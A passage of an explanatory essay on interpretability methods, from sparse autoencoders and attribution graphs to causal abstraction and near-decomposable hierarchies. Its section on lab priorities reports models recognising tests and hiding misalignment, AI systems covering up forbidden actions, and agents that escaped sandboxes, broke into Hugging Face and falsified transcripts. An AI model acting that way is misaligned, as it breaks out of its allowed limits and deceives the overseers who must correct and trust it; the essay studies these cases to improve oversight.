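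But the patched run had A = 1 and B = 1, which no message can produce, because A is zero whenever B is above zero. This causes no problem here because only a weighted sum follows. In a deep network, later layers may respond to an impossible state in ways they never would in normal use.

A patch can also make an important part look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later one partly compensated. Models seem to have similar backups for facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So although a large effect is good evidence that an activation matters, a small one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

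### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and patching both require a researcher to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of what is there. An autoencoder is a second network that takes in a hidden state h, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises

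‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are above zero for any one token. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers then describe a feature, by hand or with a language model, based on the texts that activate it most. One description might be "text in French".

The penalty can favour features that differ from the model's own. In the toy example, the hidden state for a French text about a dog is (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the "French" arrow and the "dog" arrow. An autoencoder with those two features rebuilds it perfectly with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a spare feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds it equally well with a single activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. If French texts about dogs are common enough, training will favour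 a feature for that combination, even though the model represents the two properties separately.

Autoencoders also lose information. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a language model that runs on an autoencoder's rebuilt version of its hidden states at just one layer usually predicts text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of the time. Bushnaq thought that few people outside the field realised how large the loss was, partly because papers reported it on a scale that made it look small.

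A more basic worry is that sparse autoencoders may not find the model's features at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training autoencoders on synthetic activations made from features they had chosen, so that they knew the right answer. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the true features.

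The researchers then turned to activations from real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with crippled ones. In the crippled versions, they held either the feature directions or the pattern of activation to random values and trained only the rest. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or models can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
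| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a model's answer by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines were only partly random, since part of each one could still adapt. But if features with random directions get descriptions nearly as good, a tidy description can't be strong evidence that the model uses a feature in its computation. It may only show that a long enough list of directions will contain many that respond to something recognisable.

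Autoencoders may still help researchers find hypotheses to test. Nanda says they did well in his team's tests when researchers did not know what was going on and needed ideas they would not have thought of. They did worse than probes at detecting a known concept, and worse than steering vectors (directions added to the hidden states to push the model's behaviour one way) at manipulating one. These findings are reasonably consistent, since a hypothesis can come from a flawed source as long as somebody then tests it on the model.

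### Attribution graphs

A list of features, even an accurate one, doesn't explain how a model gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs try to trace the steps behind a single output. They use transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its input. A transcoder feature has a direction e that it reads from and a direction d that it writes to. Its activation is

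a = max(0, x · e + c)

where x is the input to the layer and c is a threshold. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in roughly these steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate all of the model's feed-forward blocks.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, and record where attention moved information and how far the transcoders were off.
3. Replace the blocks with the transcoders, keep the attention patterns fixed as recorded, and add the errors back in as unexplained nodes.
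4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and discard the weak links.

In the simplest case, feature s adds a_s × (d_s · e_t) to the input of feature t, where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction s writes to, and e_t is the direction t reads from. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and the dot product of its write direction with the read direction of a "Texas" feature is 0.6, then "Dallas" adds 1.2 to the input of "Texas".

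In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and put in California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is about as good as post hoc explanation gets, because the graph predicted the result of an intervention that nobody had used to build it.

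Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without the recorded errors, the best replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. The researchers also grouped related features by hand, and some of the neatness of the finished diagrams comes from that grouping.

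Another gap is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. They can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why attention moved it. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to fill this gap in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its design has a transcoder for the feed-forward blocks, one for the values that attention carries, and one that reconstructs the attention patterns using about 10 to 20 active features per token.

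### When many explanations fit

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every input. They then asked which logic gates the parts of each circuit could represent, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

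They also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and searching the network for activations that matched it. Several algorithms matched, and a single algorithm could match activations in several places in the network.

The alternatives can differ in ways that matter to an engineer. XOR can be described as "one or the other, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These descriptions agree on every input, but only the first has a step that checks for "both". If that check were faulty, an engineer who believed the second description would not know there was such a check to inspect.

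Networks this small may be unusually ambiguous. A large model has to behave correctly in far more situations, which could rule out many alternative explanations, but it also has far more parts from which to construct them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That seems right for an overseer deciding whether to trust an output, but less so for one who has to identify what caused a failure.

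### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A more recent approach is to hand the activations to another language model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert hidden states from one model into the input of a second, and train the second to answer questions about them in ordinary language. Training minimises

−log p(answer | question, h)

which rewards the oracle for giving a high probability to the known correct answer. An overseer can then ask something for which no one has trained a probe, such as "What is this model trying to hide?" The best oracles matched or beat other methods that use a model's internals on all four of the team's test tasks, and they beat every method on three. They could also recover facts and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a model, although their own training included no activations from such models.

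An oracle needs correct answers to learn from, but nobody knows the correct answers for much of what a large model represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations, so it favors descriptions that contain the information the second copy needs.

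The team used this method at Anthropic to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the team confirmed the findings with independent methods. On an automated benchmark, AI agents with these descriptions were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

Both methods produce fluent text, so readers can easily mistake a plausible answer for a faithful one. An oracle may guess from what usually goes with the topic. The two-copy method can produce false details, because training does not penalize a wrong detail if the second copy has learned to ignore it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful or interpretable descriptions, though they find that the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. The explainer is also as opaque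 as the model it explains. It is probably safest to treat its answers as the auditors did, as leads to check by another method.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Many of these methods exist because researchers concluded that individual neurons made no sense. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that the AI startup Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that they were wrong. Cammarata was well placed to judge, because in 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition.

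That circuit was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from the 2010s. A car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons, and the two researchers interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later layers to use. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination. He also revisited a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he thinks it was responding to a V shape that they share.

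His best evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when he used later improvements to the architecture and kept the size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. They did not have more arbitrary mixtures of unrelated things, which they should have had if crowding causes these mixtures.

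This conflicts with the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues less than it might seem to. Real cars have a lot in common, but the features in those experiments were synthetic and unrelated, so a crowded network had no broader category to represent instead.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

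Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This explains that neuron well, but it also shows why the 90% figure is hard to interpret, because with enough ingenuity someone could find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Cammarata says the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how far down one looks among the weaker activations, and he advises against relying on it too heavily.

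*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

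The figures of 90% and 0.01% measure different things, so both can be true. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how a model writes a proof or comes to deceive a user, just as someone could know what every transistor in a computer does without understanding most of a program it runs.

The part of the claim about single neurons is easier to test, and Goodfire has begun to do so. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron under study. Using only that description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95%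 accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since even a description as vague as "something about Colorado" can be enough to pass it.

A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neurons token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated activations, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. But this result was for strong activations, which the descriptions fit best, and the researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

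inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
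|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a perfect description that took ten seconds to read, a person would need 33 days without a break to read them all for one token. In the last section's terms, the model would be decomposable but far from simulatable. This is one reason some researchers train networks with far fewer connections.

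In the same study, the expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

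Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, support a version of Cammarata's claim by looking at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

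The two sides may also be right about different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry everything that later layers need, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, people could read many neurons directly but would still need other methods for the hidden states that connect them.

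Cammarata is probably right that researchers gave up on neurons too early. There is much less evidence for the stronger hope that readable neurons will add up to a readable model. No outside group has tested the 90% figure yet, but inneratom-ai is planning to.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

For years, the most ambitious goal in the field was to reverse-engineer a whole model, so that somebody could check, for example, that it contained no deception. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had moved away from this goal. It says it now tries to directly solve problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence, choosing those where it has an advantage and measuring progress by experiment.

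Nanda gave two reasons in his talk. The first was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and he doesn't think he learned much from this. It learned more when it asked what the autoencoders were good for and compared them with simpler methods on specific tasks.

The other was a success at Anthropic that needed no reverse engineering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour at all in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers recorded its activations on a prompt that told it that it was in a test and on another that told it that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activations as it ran:

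h′ = h − α(h_test − h_real)

where α sets the strength. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so the researchers could go back to measuring how it behaved. Such a crude subtraction might change other things as well, but the result could be checked against behaviour, which is what Nanda wants from research. His team now tries to find an objective task that stands in for a future safety problem, and it aims to review exploratory work after about two weeks to see whether it has produced anything true and useful. He doesn't expect interpretability to solve safety by itself.

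Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes what models are thinking at different levels of abstraction.

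Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with the failures of earlier methods. Developers currently monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes down, and he expects this to become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things.

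The investigation of a breach in July 2026 shows how far practice is from explaining models by their internal workings. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could still run the main model involved.

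Better access might not have been enough. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. The methods in this section work best on a short prompt with a clear answer, like the Dallas prompt.

These explanations may be more useful for judging repairs. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, a kind of failed repair that an overseer who saw only the test scores would approve.

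## When do the upper levels of a hierarchy explain the lower ones?

The methods in the last section start with a finished network and search it for parts that people can name. If developers built the network as a hierarchy instead, an overseer might need to look at only a few of its parts. The classic argument for this comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. He defined a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems, each made of smaller subsystems, down to some lowest level.

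### Rooms, cubicles and thermometers

Simon's main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

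Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable, because interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only in aggregate. The details inside one room therefore don't matter to the next, and after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperature.

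He thought this was a major reason why people can understand complicated things. We can study how two countries interact without studying how each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other. But he also considered the possibility that we mostly see hierarchies because we don't understand other kinds of complex systems. A large neural network could be one of those systems.

Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain why hierarchies are common in nature. Both build watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus puts each watch together in one go, and it falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a bigger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish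 a watch. By the same logic, complex things have time to evolve only if they grow out of stable pieces.

This argument gives little reason to expect a hierarchy inside a neural network. Training usually adjusts all the parameters together, so it doesn't need parts that stay intact when assembly is interrupted. A designer who wants the network to be nearly decomposable probably has to make it so.

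### Thirty checks instead of 1,000

Suppose a port authority uses a model to rate how dangerous it would be for a ship to sail. The model takes 1,000 sensor readings, each from 0 (fine) to 10 (dangerous), and groups them in tens, like the parts of Hora's watch. Ten readings go into a sub-score such as "cooling", ten sub-scores go into a score such as "engine", and ten scores go into the overall rating. At every level the model takes the highest of the ten numbers below, on the theory that a ship is only as safe as its worst part.

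A ship gets a rating of 9, and an inspector wants to know why. She looks at the ten scores and finds that the engine has a 9. Among the ten engine sub-scores, cooling has a 9, and among the ten cooling readings, she finds a 9 for the coolant pump, having looked at 30 numbers instead of 1,000.

The inspector can also use the same 30 numbers to work out what a repair would do. Suppose the next-highest cooling reading is 4, the next-highest engine sub-score is 6 and the next-highest score is 5. If the crew gets the pump's reading down to 1, the cooling sub-score falls to 4, and the engine score and the rating both fall to 6. She doesn't need to see the other 990 readings, because they affect the rating only through scores and sub-scores she has already seen.

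The hierarchy also reduces the number of interactions a person has to understand. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, and in an unstructured model any pair might interact. The hierarchy has 111 groups of ten (100 at the bottom, ten in the middle and one at the top), with 45 pairs in each. That makes 4,995 pairs, a hundredth as many.

Following a single path works especially well here because the model takes the highest number. If it took averages, hundreds of slightly high readings could produce a high rating, and no single path would explain it. The inspector could still predict the effect of fixing the pump from 30 numbers. But the best explanation of the rating might be "everything is a bit worn", and she would do better to stop at the ten scores.

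### What the saving depends on

The inspector relies on three conditions. Each intermediate number must represent what it is labeled as, the parts must affect each other only through those numbers, and she must be able to use her understanding of the upper levels to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. Any of these conditions can fail without changing the diagram of the model.

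Labels can be wrong. If somebody swaps the labels "cooling" and "lubrication", the ratings don't change and the numbers still add up, but the inspector sends an engineer to the wrong pump. On a ship, the inspector would soon notice that the readings under "cooling" were oil pressures, but in a neural network, the level below may consist of more numbers whose labels are just as doubtful.

A label can also be right but incomplete. Suppose one of the ten inputs to "cooling" is the ship's age, included only to help interpret the other nine. The readings are whole numbers, and the model has learned to add the age to the sub-score in hundredths. A 23-year-old ship whose worst cooling reading is 6 gets a sub-score of 6.23, which the inspector's screen shows as 6. The next level up drops the decimals and takes the highest sub-score, as it should, but then adds 2 if the decimals indicate a ship over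 20 years old. Two ships with the same ten sub-scores on the screen can therefore get engine scores of 6 and 8.

The diagram shows every connection in this model, but the leakage that Madsen and colleagues describe is still a problem. Showing the inspector more decimal places would not help much, because .23 looks like noise. A better test is to change 6.23 to 6 inside the model and see whether the engine score changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that operations that set a single digit of a number follow the same rules as operations that set a whole variable, so a researcher can treat 6 and .23 as two variables and change either one alone. In a neural network, it is hard to know which "digits" to change.

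The second condition fails if, for example, the fuel tank's temperature also feeds directly into the engine score. The inspector then finds an engine score of 9 but no engine sub-score above 4. She cannot trace the high score any further down, and its cause could be any of the 900 readings outside the engine.

Simon's theory allows weak connections between parts only if their combined effect is also weak. Suppose each of those 900 readings adds a thousandth of its value to the engine score. None of them matters by itself, but if they average 3, together they add 2.7. Because every reading has the same weight, the inspector needs only one extra number, their average, which is the equivalent of Simon's thermometer. If the weights differ, the plain average is not enough.

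*Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about his later work, points out that non-linearity is also a problem for near-decomposability. A threshold is one example. If the port holds back every ship rated 8 or above, a connection that adds 0.1 to the rating makes no difference to most ships but causes a ship rated 7.9 to be held back.

The third condition can fail even when the labels are accurate and there are no hidden connections. Suppose one pump has driven both cooling and lubrication on every ship so far, so the two sub-scores have always been equal. The model has learned to ignore "cooling" and rely on "lubrication". The inspector believes the engine score is the highest of the ten sub-scores, and this has been correct for every ship on record. Then a ship with two separate pumps arrives, its cooling fails, and the model lets it sail. The records could not have revealed the mistake,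 but setting "cooling" to 10 inside the model would have, because the engine score would not have moved.

### Causal abstraction

These conditions have a precise counterpart in the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018) proposed several of the theory's central definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models*. They thought the definitions could help explain AI, where a causal model is often available but too complicated for people to understand.

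Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. An intervention i sets some of the variables in L to chosen values, and L_i is the model after that change. Two maps connect the levels: τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, H is an exact transformation of L if

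τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we change the detailed model, run it and then summarise the result. On the right, we translate the change into the simple model's terms and run the simple model. The two routes have to end in the same place.

The ship with the decimals fails this test. Suppose τ drops the decimals and every other engine sub-score is below 6. Setting "cooling" to 6.23 or to 6.05 then translates into "set cooling to 6", but the detailed model gives an engine score of 8 in the first case and 6 in the second. The simple model can give only one answer for both, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

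The equation alone allows some strange maps. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes exact transformation as arguably too flexible, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the two models can agree under every intervention without showing where L represents each variable of H. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable of H its own non-overlapping group of variables in L. Any variables left over play no part in the simple model. This is closer to what an inspector wants, since she needs to know which number represents "cooling".

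### One interchange intervention

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network follows an algorithm. They copy an internal value from one run into another, as in activation patching, and compare the result with what the algorithm predicts.

A standard example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, in the sense that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, P (whether the first pair matches) and Q (whether the second pair matches), and answers yes if P and Q are the same.

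Geiger, Harding and Icard set the weights of a small network by hand so that it solves this puzzle. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the first layer, in a lightly adapted version, is

- N₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and N₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- N₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and N₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The rest of the network adds up each pair of neurons, d₁ = N₁ + N₂ and d₂ = N₃ + N₄, and computes

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

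It answers yes if y is zero. The proposed map sets P to yes if N₁ and N₂ are equal, and Q to yes if N₃ and N₄ are equal.

Now take two inputs. The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), in which only the first pair matches. The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), in which only the second pair matches. We run the network on both, then run it on the base again with N₃ and N₄ copied from the source:

| Run | N₁ to N₄ | P | Q | y | Network's answer |
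|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | No | 0.01 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| Base with N₃ and N₄ from source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts this yes, because P from the base and Q from the source are both yes. The network's output was no for both original inputs, so it can't have produced the yes by repeating either output.

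With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source on which to test Q. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions in which the network and the algorithm agree. Some of these tests are too easy because Q is the same in both runs. The algorithm then predicts no change, so a network would pass even if N₃ and N₄ did nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application of this method to trained language networks, therefore emphasized pairs in which the intervention changed the output.

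Accuracy is also an average, so it depends on which interventions the researchers try. If a map for the ship model scored 99% and all the failures involved old ships, an inspector at a port full of old ships should not rely on it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow for this by letting the person applying the theory choose the interventions and the measure of disagreement.

### When the map does the work

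In a trained network, P and Q are unlikely to be represented by separate neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on this puzzle could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found a match only after rotating the hidden state, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

Researchers usually find the rotation by training. In distributed alignment search, a map φ turns the hidden state into a new list of numbers. The researchers copy some of those numbers from the source run into the base run, use the inverse of φ to turn the list back into a hidden state, and let the network continue. Training adjusts φ, but not the network's parameters, so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

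So the researchers are training the map to pass the test. If it is flexible enough, it may pass whatever the network does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of how a map can find a variable that a system never computes. Their circuit for the puzzle computes P, separately computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and never checks the second pair by itself. P and the answer together determine Q, so if P is yes and the answer is no, Q must be no. A map that encodes this relationship can identify Q as a variable in the circuit. But to set P to no while leaving Q alone, a researcher has to change P and also replace the function that computes the answer. By the formal definition, with no restriction on the map, this circuit implements the algorithm, though most people would say it doesn't.

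Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is very general. If φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that each layer has at least one hidden state leading to each possible answer, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

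Roughly, the proof works because the map φ can behave like a lookup table. Each input produces a unique hidden state, so φ can identify the inputs involved. It can then send the network to some hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer, so all the knowledge of the algorithm is in φ.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names recur and picks the other person. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models of every size before any training, when their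 parameters were still random. A random network isn't following an algorithm for choosing names, so a perfect score there gives no information about the network.

The most complex maps scored over 80% on an untrained network in a version of the matching puzzle. But training may fail to find a map even when one exists. For one algorithm, which stored the first object and did everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every type of map. The researchers think their non-linear maps were not powerful enough in that case.

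### Which maps should count?

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, often only rotations. This assumes that networks store each variable along fixed directions in their hidden states. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps tracked the model's own ability during training much more closely than that of nonlinear maps, as one would hope. Sutter, Minder and colleagues were inclined to read this as support for the linear assumption but could not justify that inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself.

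Researchers still dispute whether the assumption is true. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But they also describe small recurrent networks that store variables much as the ship's decimals do. These networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They stored each symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its place in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. When a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line at different scales. A linear map can't separate them, just as multiplying by a single fixed number can't turn both 6.23 into 6 and 7.23 into 7. Someone who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that the network had no such variables.

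Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere, the model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. With made-up numbers, let the gender neuron be −3 for "The man next to the counter" and 3 for "The woman next to the counter". The number direction is −1 in both cases, and the model chooses a plural verb only if it is above zero. The map replaces these two values with their sum and difference, which is a 45-degree rotation apart from the scale. Then we copy the sum from the second sentence into the first:

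| Sentence | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man … | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| The woman … | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| The man …, with the copied sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The number direction is now 2, so the model continues with "are". The model uses number to choose between "is" and "are", but the test seems to show that it uses the subject's gender, because the map has encoded gender in the number direction.

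The researchers found such features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B they did it with gender and verb number. In Llama 3.1 8B they looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, which, unlike the gender example, a researcher might reasonably expect to find. The model correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81, and with the trained map such interventions often worked. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map could therefore control the answer through dimensions the model hardly needed. As the paper acknowledges, other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

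Pure rotations were less effective at producing these false features, though the paper proves that they can produce them under stricter conditions. Limiting how much a map can magnify differences might also help, since parasite features may depend on stretching a small difference until it changes the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a limit for a different purpose, allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This limit assumes that anything important to the model is already large enough to read, which would rule out the ship's age in the decimals.

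Another approach is to judge a map by how well it works on new cases. In the names task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned particular names rather than the order in which names recur.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply to the theorem around this idea. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that physical systems implement computations far too easily if any mapping is allowed. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. A good explanation should also predict the system's behavior in untested situations. If a child solves the matching puzzle with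 shapes and faces by working out P and Q, she should also manage it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

This is a sensible standard for overseers, who mostly care about untried cases, but it assumes that the new cases differ from the old ones in the ways that matter. If a thousand new ships all had a single pump, the inspector could have tested her picture of the engine on each one and learned nothing.

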